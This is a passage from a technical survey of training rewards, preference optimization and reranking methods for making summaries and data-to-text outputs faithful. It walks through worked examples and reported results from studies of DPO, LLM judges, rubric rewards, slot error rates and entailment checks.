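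where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks, $|S|$ is the length of the summary and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. Without the length penalty, the summarizer could do well by keeping most of the history. The comparison is with the original text, so no reference can introduce errors, but low precision may be the fault of the reconstructing model and not of the summary.

Other rewards measure whether a summary is useful for a task. In *Less Is More* (2025), a model condenses retrieved documents, and a frozen LLM uses the condensed text to answer the user's question. The reward depends on how closely the LLM's answer matches the known correct answer. If the condensed text states the right answer without support from the documents, it still earns the full reward. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) similarly rewards a summary of a student's past answers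 for helping another model predict the student's responses.

Questions can also guide revision without training the model. In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025), some LLM agents write quizzes to check a summary of a long document, and others revise the summary in response. However, each new document requires several rounds of generation.

Recent clinical systems tend to use question answering for evaluation but use other checks as rewards. *ReportQA* (2026) fills templates to make questions about medical findings, has an LLM answer them from a generated radiology report, and uses the share of correct answers as its score. This score can cover details of a finding that older metrics miss, because those metrics mostly check whether the finding is present.

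*ASCRIBE* (2026), which works on Thai clinical notes, trains with the claim-based rewards of Jhaveri and colleagues. Like question answering in both directions, these rewards measure both faithfulness and omissions, but they don't require writing questions and comparing answers. The system for doctor-patient conversations that uses DAPO instead rewards overlap in medical concepts, which takes even less computation but requires a reference note.

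Rewards described as "question-aware" do not always involve question answering. In *Reinforcement Learning for Abstractive Question Summarization with Question-aware Semantic Rewards*, Yadav, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained a model to shorten patients' long questions. Their rewards compare the type of question (such as dosage or treatment) and its medical topic with those of a reference. Training with these rewards raised ROUGE-L from 46.52 to 48.19. One patient wanted to know which company makes the drug bromocriptine. The original model's summary was "what is bromocriptine?", while the trained model produced a question about the drug's manufacturer and price. The annotators counted the second summary as perfect, although the reference covers only the manufacturer and the patient had already stated the price.

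## Can automatic and LLM judgments supply the preferences for training a summarizer?

CONSEQ sorted summaries into a good set and a bad set. Training on preferences instead compares summaries of the same article and usually keeps only their order. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) collected a large set of these comparisons from people, trained a model to predict which summary people would prefer, and used its predictions as a reward. But such judgments cover overall quality, of which faithfulness is only one part, and detailed judgments are expensive. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of more than $30,000 for human feedback on 2,025 summaries. Researchers have therefore tried replacing human judgments with automatic scorers, LLM judges or a fixed rule.

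### Ranking a model's own candidates

Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, generated several summaries of each article by diverse beam search and ordered them with a scorer. They then trained the summarizer until its own probabilities followed the same order. For candidates $S_1, S_2, \dots$ from best to worst, the loss is

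$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j>i}\max\left(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\right)$$

where $f$ is the summary's log-probability, adjusted for length. A pair adds to the loss unless the better summary leads by a margin, and the margin grows with the distance between the two in the ranking.

Here are three candidates for the bridge story, with invented numbers:

| Rank | Candidate | Scorer | $f$ |
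|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council will close Mill Road bridge for repairs. | 0.96 | −0.9 |
| 2 | The council will close Mill Road bridge for repairs until June. | 0.30 | −0.6 |
| 3 | Mill Road bridge will close until June. | 0.10 | −0.8 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first and second candidates add −0.6 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.4 to the loss, and the first and third add −0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3. The second already leads the third by more than the margin, so that pair adds nothing. The update therefore raises the probability of the first candidate and lowers that of the other two. The size of the scores has no effect, so the loss would be the same if the scorer had given 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94.

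Chern and colleagues added this loss to the standard training loss and needed only 1,000 training articles from each dataset. They compared ROUGE, DAE, and BARTScore as scorers for the ranking. BARTScore is the log-probability that a separate BART model assigns to the summary given the source. Higher is better in every column of this table.

| Ranked by | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-L | BARTScore | DAE | XSum ROUGE-L | BARTScore | DAE |
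|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 42.27 | −1.43 | 36.28 | 38.78 | −2.42 | 32.75 |
| BARTScore | 36.63 | −0.78 | 88.92 | 33.46 | −1.87 | 37.48 |
| DAE | 38.19 | −0.80 | 89.48 | 36.57 | −2.38 | 40.91 |

On CNN/DailyMail, training with either faithfulness scorer raised the other's score almost as much as its own, which is good held-out evidence of improved faithfulness. Copying from the source could produce the same pattern, but the study did not measure copying. On XSum, ranking by DAE left BARTScore almost unchanged. The baseline also makes the gains look larger, because ranking by ROUGE can make a summarizer less faithful than standard training does.

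### Protecting ROUGE while ranking for faithfulness

The results in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality* (Dixit, Wang and Chen, 2023) show that last effect. Its method, EFactSum, uses the same ranking loss but uses two measures to choose the candidates.

1. Generate six candidates per article, partly with a summarizer that earlier work had already trained to be more faithful.
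2. Split them into faithful and unfaithful with FactCC, and skip the article unless each group has at least two.
3. Keep the faithful candidates with the highest ROUGE scores and an equal number of unfaithful ones with the lowest.
4. Train the summarizer to rank the first group above the second.

A faithful summary that says little about the main point tends to have a low ROUGE score, so it rarely becomes a positive example. BRIO, in the second row, is an earlier method that applies the ranking loss to ROUGE alone.

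| Training | XSum ROUGE-L | FactCC | DAE error | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-L | FactCC | DAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.26 | 24.33 | 0.426 | 39.41 | 49.07 | 0.049 |
| BRIO | 40.13 | 21.47 | 0.452 | 44.02 | 30.35 | 0.093 |
| EFactSum | 39.45 | 30.48 | 0.417 | 40.92 | 60.74 | 0.041 |

EFactSum improved faithfulness without the usual drop in ROUGE, and its summaries copied less from the articles. When Dixit and colleagues chose the candidates by FactCC alone, XSum ROUGE-L fell to 38.34 and FactCC was 29.83, so selecting by ROUGE as well did not reduce the gain in faithfulness.

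The size of that gain on XSum remains in doubt. The ranking used FactCC, which barely correlates with human judgments on that dataset. The score from DAE, the held-out metric, improved by only 2 percent.

In one example, the original summarizer wrote that Goldman Sachs would no longer interview students face to face, although the article says second-round interviews stay in person. EFactSum wrote only that the bank is changing how it hires students, which is faithful but less informative.

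### What a pair of summaries does in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only two summaries of a source, one marked as chosen ($y^w$) and one as rejected ($y^l$). Its loss follows from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a reward $r$, a penalty of weight $\beta$ and a starting model $p_0$, the best possible model is

$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

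where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, sets the probability that a judge prefers $y^w$ to $\sigma\left(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\right)$, where $\sigma$ is the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In that difference, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. This is what makes the method practical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible summary. Putting the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ gives the loss

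$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{p_0(y^w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{p_0(y^l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training with this loss requires neither a reward model nor new samples from the summarizer.

Suppose the chosen summary is "The council will close Mill Road bridge for repairs" and the rejected one adds "until June". At the start, $p_\theta$ equals $p_0$, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Later the model gives the chosen summary twice its original probability and the rejected one a quarter. With $\beta = 0.5$, the difference in brackets is 0.5 × (0.69 + 1.39) = 1.04, and the loss is 0.30. This pair's effect on training is now about half as strong as at the start, and it keeps shrinking as the difference grows.

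As with policy gradients, the words that the two summaries share cancel out, so the whole update comes from "for repairs" and "until June". Training on two summaries that differ only in an error therefore targets exactly that error.

One weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the relative probability of the two summaries, so it falls even if both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops more. The lost probability then goes to other texts, and the loss does not control which ones.

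### Assuming that beam search is more faithful

The cheapest way to label pairs is a rule. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, always marked the beam search summary as chosen and a random sample as rejected. They made one pair for each source in the validation data and used no scorer at all. These are the results for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on the Reddit posts of TL;DR:

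| Training | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.21 | 64.18 | 26.74 |
| Human preferences, PPO | 83.10 | 54.40 | 23.55 |
| Human preferences, DPO | 88.12 | 61.70 | 27.24 |
| Supervised, on beam search summaries | 89.90 | 76.58 | 24.38 |
| DPO, beam search over sample | 91.61 | 72.10 | 26.10 |

Training on human preferences lowered both faithfulness scores, while the rule raised them. With BART on XSum, the rule raised AlignScore by 4.6 points, from 61.86 to 66.42, and using lookahead summaries as the chosen summaries raised it further to 68.85. Across three models and two datasets, most of the rule's other gains in AlignScore were smaller, between 0.4 and 4.3 points.

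It is less clear what the model learned from the pairs. For GPT-J, Choi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 5, which makes the choice of words nearly random. The rejected summaries had an average AlignScore of 25, against 89 for the chosen ones, and shared few words with the references, so the two could be told apart without detecting subtle errors. The researchers also swapped the labels, treating the random text as chosen and the beam search summary as rejected. AlignScore fell only from 89.21 to 87.59, a surprisingly small drop if the model had been learning faithfulness from the labels.

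The method failed when the training pairs were made harder by using the greedy summary as the rejected one. AlignScore fell to 51.96 and ROUGE-L to 0.87, so the output no longer resembled summaries. Choi and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity between the preferred and rejected summaries.

Three rounds of this training, with each new model's beam search summaries as the chosen ones, made the summaries more faithful but also more extractive. By the third round, the paper's example summary was nearly a copy of the post's title.

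### Letting two scorers vote

The rule's labels may also explain the failure. BART's first two beam candidates on XSum are almost equally faithful on average, so always choosing the first is probably little better than choosing at random for any single article. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* also uses pairs of similar summaries, but it uses scorers to decide which one is better.

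The study uses two scorers, SummaC and SBERTScore, the second of which compares the meaning of summary and source sentences. Their scores are on different scales, but each can be used to choose one summary in a pair. Training uses only the pairs on which both scorers agree, which excluded 27 to 37 percent of pairs. The next table gives AlignScore results for BART trained with DPO on XSum. AlignScore was not used to label the pairs. Standard training scored 61.9.

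| Pair | Labelled by rule | Labelled by two scorers |
|---|---|---|
| First and second beam candidates | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| First beam candidate and greedy summary | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| First beam candidate and random sample | 66.4 | 72.0 |

When scorers labeled the pairs, the similar pairs worked best and the dissimilar ones worst, which is the reverse of what happened with the rule's labels. Similar pairs seem to hurt only when many of their labels are wrong.

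Labels from either scorer alone were less reliable than labels on which both agreed. For LLaMA on XSum, with pairs of beam search and greedy summaries, training on labels from SummaC alone lowered AlignScore from 86.1 to 84.3, while training only on pairs where the two scorers agreed raised it to 87.1. For GPT-J on TL;DR, however, keeping the pairs on which the scorers disagreed gave higher scores.

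Stronger summarizers had less room to improve. LLaMA reached 88.7 in its best setting, and a DeepSeek model went from 82.5 to 83.2. Copying could explain part of BART's 25-point rise, since sentences close to the source score high on SBERTScore, SummaC and AlignScore, but the main results include no measure of it.

ChatGPT compared the summaries for overall quality, including coherence and informativeness, and chose the new LLaMA and DeepSeek summaries over those from standard training in only 39 to 43 percent of cases. The reason it gave was the extra detail in the standard summaries. The new models had left out details, some of them unnecessary, and so had fewer chances to make a mistake.

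### Coarse and detailed feedback from an LLM judge

An LLM judge can score completeness as well as faithfulness, so its preferences need not favour summaries that leave information out. Song and colleagues tested how detailed the judgments should be. They collected summaries of 14,000 documents from 13 models, ranging from BART to GPT-4 Turbo. The documents came from seven datasets, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings. About 125,000 summaries remained after they removed failed cases.

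In the most detailed setting, the judge marked each sentence as supported or not and checked which key facts the summary covered. This gave percentages for faithfulness, completeness (the share of key facts covered) and conciseness (the share of sentences that convey a key fact). In the other settings, the judge gave grades from 1 to 5. The chosen summary in each pair had to average at least 80 percent, or a grade of 4. The rejected summary had to be at least 20 points or one grade lower. Each setting produced 92,000 pairs for DPO with Llama-3-8B.

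| Judge and feedback | Correlation with human scores | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| 8B model, one grade | 0.36 | 83.6 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| 70B model, one grade | 0.47 | 87.8 | 59.5 | 51.4 |
| 70B model, three grades | 0.59 | 88.9 | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| 70B model, sentences and key facts | 0.65 | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 |

Training on the weak judge's feedback made the summarizer less faithful. Asking the 70B judge for three grades instead of one changed little, but having it check individual sentences and facts helped a lot. The grades were a poor basis for preference pairs because the judge gave nearly every summary by a large language model a 4 or higher. With three grades, 81 percent of the rejected summaries came from older models such as BART, so the summarizer mostly learned the difference between old and new systems.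 With sentence and fact checks, 31 percent came from older models.

The evaluation favours the last row because it used the same sentence-and-fact procedure as the best feedback, again with a large Llama 3 model. Song and colleagues report the same trends with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

Training on a single quality lowered another. Pairs selected only for faithfulness raised it to 94.2 percent, just one point above the combined version, but completeness fell slightly below the untrained model's. Pairs selected only for completeness lowered faithfulness to 84.6 percent.

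### Is it enough to imitate the preferred summaries?

Song and colleagues tried a simpler use of the same judgments, supervised training on only the best-rated summary of each document. Faithfulness reached 89.4 percent, or 90.3 percent when they chose the summary for faithfulness alone, compared with 93.1 percent for DPO. Training on the human-written references lowered faithfulness to 77.4 percent. All the supervised models copied much more from the source, while DPO barely changed the amount of copying.

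DPO had more data in this comparison, with 92,000 pairs against one summary for each of 14,000 documents. It still reached 91.4 percent with only 13,000 pairs, so the extra data doesn't explain the difference. Choi and colleagues found mostly similar results. Across three models and two datasets, DPO had a higher AlignScore than supervised training on the chosen summaries in five of six cases, although supervised training scored higher on FactCC for GPT-J on TL;DR. The rejected summaries evidently help the model learn what to avoid.

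Reinforcement learning on the same judgments did worse than either. Song and colleagues trained an 8B reward model to predict the judge's scores and used it with PPO, and faithfulness fell to 84.2 percent. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which had trouble learning the scores.

Some researchers create the rejected summaries by inserting errors into good ones. The results depend heavily on the kind and number of errors. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports the best results with pairs that include both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, and worse results when the rejected summaries contain far more errors. Such errors may be too easy to recognize, like the random samples of Choi and colleagues. *TrueBrief* also reports that one rejected summary per chosen summary works better than several.

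### LLM judges and rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used an LLM judge directly as the reward in GRPO. Jhaveri and colleagues, for example, use a claim-based reward for clinical notes. A judge can also use a rubric, a checklist written for each request.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared such rewards for long answers, using 4,000 training requests, half of which came with a document. For each request, two language models each wrote a rubric of required and optional points, and a third merged the two rubrics. During training, the judge labeled each sentence of the answer as supported or not and recorded which rubric points the answer covered. The support reward $G$ is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise. The coverage reward $C$ gives up to 0.8 for the required points, and the rest for optional points once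 the answer covers all the required ones.

These are Qwen3-4B's results on FACTS Grounding, a test in which answers must rely on a supplied document. Two judges from different companies evaluated the answers, and the last two columns come from Gemini.

| Reward | Fully supported (Gemini) | Fully supported (GPT-OSS) | Coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.7% | 41.7% | 64.5% | 9.7 |
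| $G$ | 85.5% | 77.0% | 45.6% | 4.6 |
| $0.5G + 0.5C$ | 63.7% | 58.2% | 75.0% | 14.0 |
| $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1$ for relevance | 60.8% | 55.1% | 78.7% | 15.5 |
| $C$ | 27.1% | 23.0% | 87.8% | 28.5 |

With $G$ alone, the model wrote half as many factual sentences and covered much less of the information needed to answer the request. With $C$ alone, the answers tripled in length and most contained errors. Training with both rewards improved on the untrained model in both respects.

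An all-or-nothing measure penalizes long answers, because every added sentence is another chance to fail. A rough correction is to assume that each factual sentence has the same independent chance of being unsupported. Gemini's figures then imply an error rate of about 8 percent per sentence before training and 3 percent after training with $G$ alone. The two combined rewards also give 3 percent, with three times as many sentences, and $C$ alone gives between 4 and 5 percent. On this estimate, the combined rewards made each sentence as reliable as the strict reward did, and the large difference in fully supported answers comes from length.

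The strict reward also damaged skills the training did not target. Qwen's win rate on creative writing fell from 20.8 to 10.8 percent with $G$ alone, but rose to 29.2 percent with the three-part reward. Early runs with $G$ on an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shortened the answers so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

### Do judges from different model families agree?

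An improvement that only one judge confirms may reflect that judge's biases, especially if it also supplied the reward. For Qwen3-4B, Gemini and GPT-OSS ranked the rewards the same way on support, though Gemini was more lenient. For the DeepSeek model, they disagreed on whether training with $C$ alone improved support. The share of fully supported answers fell from 39.8 to 19.3 percent when judged by Gemini but rose from 33.6 to 38.5 percent when judged by GPT-OSS. The paper's main results average the two judges' scores, which hides this disagreement.

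In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) also used two judges, Qwen and Gemma, to measure whether each step of a model's reasoning follows from the text it was given. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with a reward for correct answers only. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave better answers, but its faithfulness fell from 67.7 to 63.6 percent when judged by Qwen and from 68.2 to 64.8 percent when judged by Gemma. Faithfulness also fell in the largest model and rose slightly in the middle one. A correct answer is weak evidence of faithful reasoning, since half of the reasoning traces with an unsupported step in the human-labelled test data still reached the right answer.

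Adding a reward for faithful steps raised the smallest model's faithfulness to about 74 percent according to both judges, and its answers improved further. The judges' agreement is not fully independent, because Pham and colleagues trained the reward model on labels from Qwen and Gemma judges, the same two families that evaluated the result. This problem does not affect the decline with the answer-only reward, because neither judge influenced that training.

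### Adding faithfulness to a reward or requiring it

A designer who wants faithful and informative summaries can add the two scores or pay for information only if the summary is faithful. Here are three summaries of the bridge story, with invented coverage scores:

| Summary | Faithful | Coverage | Equal weights | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Faithfulness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure and buses | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
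| Closure, buses and cracks, with an invented date | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Buses only | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.3 |

With equal weights, the faithful and informative summary wins. If coverage has four times the weight of faithfulness, the summary with the invented date wins, because its extra content outweighs the error. If faithfulness is a requirement, that summary cannot win, whatever the weights.

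*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents such trade-offs in medical advice. Training on a weighted sum of rubric criteria raised coverage, but the answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria not used in training. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same criteria so that they must be met together recovered a third of the loss in appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

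Another remedy keeps the sum but penalizes unnecessary content. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for answers in which every part is necessary and correct. On one set of medical questions, a model trained for coverage alone beat its untrained version in 10.6 percent of comparisons. With the added reward, the model won 68.0 percent and covered about as much of the rubric in fewer words.

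Under a strict condition, if every summary in a GRPO group contains an error, they all get 0 and the model can't learn which one came closest. This is common when the model is weak. A model that writes a fully supported answer 15 percent of the time would produce none in more than a quarter of groups of eight. Wang and colleagues recommend adding the scores instead, so that a single unsupported sentence doesn't cancel the credit for everything else. However, their results tables don't include a version that rewards rubric coverage only when the answer is fully supported. HARPO does impose such a condition on its writing reward, and it kept nearly all of its gain in faithfulness.

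A graded judgment allows a compromise. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LAZYMEM*, trained a model to compress old messages that an AI agent may need for a question. An LLM judge rates each compressed message for faithfulness $f$ and usefulness $u$, both from 0 to 2, and the quality score is

$$Q = \begin{cases} (f+u)/4 & \text{if } f > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } f = 0 \end{cases}$$

A useful message with no support scores 0. A fully useful but only partly faithful message scores 0.75, rising to 1 if the model corrects the imprecise part, so the reward still distinguishes between imperfect outputs. However, a fully faithful but only partly useful message also scores 0.75.

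*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains small models that reason before answering questions about a text. Each reasoning sentence earns 1 if the text supports it and −1 if not, but only when the final answer is correct, so a model can't earn the reward with supported sentences that lead to a wrong answer. The full method also rewrites reasoning from the first unsupported sentence onward. For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, it raised the share of faithful answers from 66.2 to 79.8 percent and accuracy from 44.9 to 62.3 percent. Ordinary GRPO reached 77.3 percent on faithfulness, but accuracy fell to 38.7 percent.

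## How are rerankers used when the input is data or a dialogue act?

Some generators write from structured data instead of a text. Data-to-text generation turns the fields of a table or database into sentences, as in weather reports and restaurant descriptions. In dialogue systems, one component chooses a dialogue act for each reply, and another puts the act into words. A dialogue act combines the purpose of the reply (such as informing, recommending or asking for confirmation) with the facts it should contain. Each fact pairs a slot, such as "food", with a value, such as "Italian".

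Here is an invented act with five slots:

inform(name = Luigi's, food = Italian, area = riverside, price = cheap, family-friendly = yes)

Because the input lists every fact, a checker can count the facts that a candidate leaves out, gets wrong or adds. The slot error rate divides this count by the number of slots $N$:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{missing} + \text{wrong} + \text{added}}{N}$$

| Candidate | Missing | Wrong | Added | SER |
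|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi's is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river and welcomes families. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Luigi's is a cheap Italian restaurant in the riverside area. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Luigi's is a cheap, family-friendly French restaurant by the river with a high customer rating. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |

Some studies also count repetitions, and some count a wrong value twice, once as missing and once as added. The first candidate scores 0 only if the checker matches "welcomes families" to the last slot. If the third candidate also mentioned a large garden, many checkers would miss it, because the system has no slot for gardens.

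### Recovering the input from the output

Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a sentence generator for a spoken guide to San Francisco restaurants. It writes placeholders for most values, as in "[name] serves [food] food", and the system fills in the values afterwards. Counting the placeholders shows which slots are missing or repeated. But a value like "children not allowed" has no fixed wording that a placeholder could replace, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the dialogue act from a candidate sentence.

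The generator samples 20 candidates, and the reranker returns the one with the highest

$$R = -\left(c_{\text{forward}} + c_{\text{backward}} + c_{\text{act}} + 100\,e\right)$$

The first two terms come from language models that process the sentence in opposite directions, and they are high for improbable wording. The third is high when the predicted act differs from the real one, and $e$ is the number of missing or repeated placeholders. Because $e$ has a weight of 100, a single slot error outweighs almost any difference in wording.

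On 1,039 test acts with 1,848 slots, the selected sentences had no slot errors. An older system, built from short word sequences, also chose among 20 candidates by the same error count but averaged 47.8 errors, so all 20 candidates must often have contained errors. The zero is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the same count was used to select the sentences and can't detect errors in values without placeholders. On test cases made up only of such values, the act-predicting network improved results by about 1.5 percent.

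About 60 crowdworkers compared the neural system with handcrafted rules, which also made no slot errors. They preferred the neural system's sentences in 55.2 percent of cases and found them more natural, but not significantly more informative. The workers compared whole systems, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of the reranker.

A better generator leaves fewer errors for a reranker to fix. In a second paper, *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) added a gate that learns to switch off each slot once the text has expressed it. They again reranked 20 candidates, but kept the top five. The slot error rate for restaurants was 4.15 percent without gates, 1.52 percent with hand-designed gates and 0.46 percent for the best version with learned gates.

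Dušek and Jurčíček (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings*, relied on prediction alone. Their classifier reads a candidate and marks each act type and slot value from the training data as present (1) or absent (0). The input act gives a second list of ones and zeros, and the penalty is the number of positions where the lists differ, known as the Hamming distance:

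$$\log p(y \mid x) - 100\sum_i \left|\hat{v}_i(y) - v_i(x)\right|$$

Here $v_i(x)$ comes from the input, and the classifier predicts $\hat{v}_i(y)$ from the candidate. The third Luigi's candidate would have three mismatches because it mentions French and the rating but not Italian.

The researchers used BAGEL, a very small set of 202 dialogue acts about restaurants with two reference sentences each, and counted the errors in 42 outputs by hand. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with the references.

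| Decoding | BLEU | Errors in 42 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 52.54 | 37 |
| Beam search, 100 beams | 55.84 | 32 |
| Reranking, 5 beams | 61.18 | 27 |
| Reranking, 10 beams | 62.40 | 21 |
| Reranking, 100 beams | 62.76 | 19 |

When the input described a French restaurant by the river, greedy decoding and beam search both produced a sentence about Italian food, while the reranker chose one about French food. Larger pools of candidates helped, unlike in the 2019 summary experiment, where reranking 100 candidates with a weak entailment model produced slightly more errors. The output still had almost one error for every two sentences.

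This classifier is far too strict to decide whether a single text is acceptable. In a later test on 400 outputs for another restaurant dataset, it flagged every text that experts labeled faulty, but only 12 percent of the texts it flagged were faulty. It can still be useful for reranking, since a false alarm that affects every candidate equally doesn't change their order.

### A classifier trained on artificial errors

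These methods need a fixed list of slots, but DataTuner, introduced in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (Harkous, Groves and Saffari, 2020), works with any data that can be written out as a sequence of words. Its semantic fidelity classifier reads the data and the text together and assigns one of five labels: accurate, omission, repetition, hallucination or value error. As with FactCC, the training errors are artificial. Simple rules delete a text's shortest sentence, repeat a sentence, insert one from another text, or replace a value with another from the same data.

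After an ordinary beam search with five beams, the reranker gives each candidate a score of 1 if its label is "accurate" and 0 otherwise. The generator's probability breaks ties, so if every candidate has an error, they keep their original order. A candidate with one omission then gets the same score as one with five, whereas the Hamming distance would distinguish them.

Harkous and colleagues used four datasets. WebNLG contains sets of one to seven facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and each fact has a subject, a relation and an object. Cleaned E2E describes restaurants, and ViGGO consists of dialogue acts about video games. The fourth, LDC2017T10, represents the meaning of news and web sentences as graphs.

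For each dataset, three crowdworkers judged whether each of 150 outputs conveyed all the information in a human-written reference and nothing else. The table compares the percentage of texts they rated accurate with the percentage the classifier labeled accurate.

| Dataset | Workers, before reranking | Workers, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDC2017T10 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 81.8 |
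| WebNLG | 80.0 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
| Cleaned E2E | 90.7 | 92.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| ViGGO | 82.7 | 86.0 | 92.8 | 97.2 |

The workers judged 14 more of the 600 texts accurate with reranking than without it. The gains are small but positive on all four datasets. On LDC2017T10 and WebNLG, the classifier's figures rise much more than the workers', as expected when the same model selects and evaluates the texts. DataTuner's advantage over older systems is statistically significant on three datasets, but the paper doesn't test the effect of reranking separately.

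### Where rules fail

Until then, most researchers had measured slot errors with handwritten rules that check for each value or a known paraphrase of it. On WebNLG, such rules accepted only 41.2 percent of the human-written references, while DataTuner's classifier accepted 94.7 percent. The rules can't cover every variant people use, such as "UK" for "United Kingdom".

Two of the DataTuner researchers labelled 120 texts per dataset, chosen to include many on which the classifier and the rule-based checker disagreed. On WebNLG, the classifier matched their labels for 87.5 percent of the texts, compared with 73.3 percent for the rules. The gap was smaller on ViGGO, where the vocabulary is narrower, at 92.5 percent compared with 88.3 percent.

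Values that need calculation are harder still to check. If a table gives the final score of a basketball game as 98 to 91, a writer may report a seven-point win. Seven is not in the data, so a rule that looks for listed values would treat the correct statement as added information. Harkous and colleagues mention earlier work that computes such comparisons in advance and gives them to the generator. A checker could use the same results, but only for the calculations its designers thought of.

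### Entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, replaced the rules with an ordinary entailment model that they did not train on any of the data. Simple templates first turn each fact into a sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub." Two checks follow:

1. The generated text is the premise and each fact in turn is the hypothesis. If the text fails to entail a fact, that fact is missing.
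2. All the facts together are the premise and the text is the hypothesis. If the facts fail to entail the text, it contains something unsupported.

A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three labels. The method also gives a confidence score, the lowest entailment probability in any check. For facts $d_1, \dots, d_n$, whose combination is $D$, and a text $y$, it is

$$s(D,y) = \min\left\{P(D \Rightarrow y),\; P(y \Rightarrow d_1), \dots, P(y \Rightarrow d_n)\right\}$$

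where the arrow stands for entailment. In the paper's example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and is in the riverside area. The text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." It entails the location with a probability of 0.97 but the pub with only 0.04, and the facts entail the text with 0.11. The score is therefore 0.04, and the method reports both an omission and a hallucination.

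The method agreed with a handwritten script on 93.3 percent of 13,230 outputs from 21 systems in the E2E restaurant challenge. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 of the disagreements and found the entailment model right in 45 and the script right in 34. The script, for example, did not recognize "for all the family" as a paraphrase of family-friendly. The entailment model mistakenly rejected "cheap" for a price of less than £20 and "adult only" for a restaurant that is not family-friendly, both of which people usually accept.

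The entailment method did much worse on texts with more varied wording. It matched expert labels on 97.8 percent of 400 machine-written texts but only 70.0 percent of 200 human-written ones. The handwritten script reached 99.5 and 88.5 percent, respectively. Dušek and Kasner proposed using their method for reranking but tested it only as a metric, so its effect on the choice of candidates is unknown.

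The first check, whether the output entails each input fact, doesn't suit summarization. A two-sentence summary can't entail every sentence of its article, so the check would count nearly everything the writer left out as an error. For data-to-text tasks where the generator also chooses what to include, Dušek and Kasner recommend checking only for unsupported content, or checking for omissions against the selected facts alone. When the input lists exactly what to express, the first check removes the advantage of short, safe outputs. For example, "Luigi's serves Italian food" would pass the second check, for unsupported content, but fail the first because it omits three facts.

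### Reading the generator's attention

Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, found that the generator itself provides much of the information a reranker needs. T5 and BART have a mechanism called cross-attention, which gives each part of the input a weight at every step of writing. Juraska and Walker noticed three patterns in these weights:

- Just after the model copies a value word for word, the lowest layer gives that value a very high weight.
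- Just before the model paraphrases a value, the lower half of the layers tends to give it a high weight.
- When the model is about to end the text, the weights often point to a slot it has left out.

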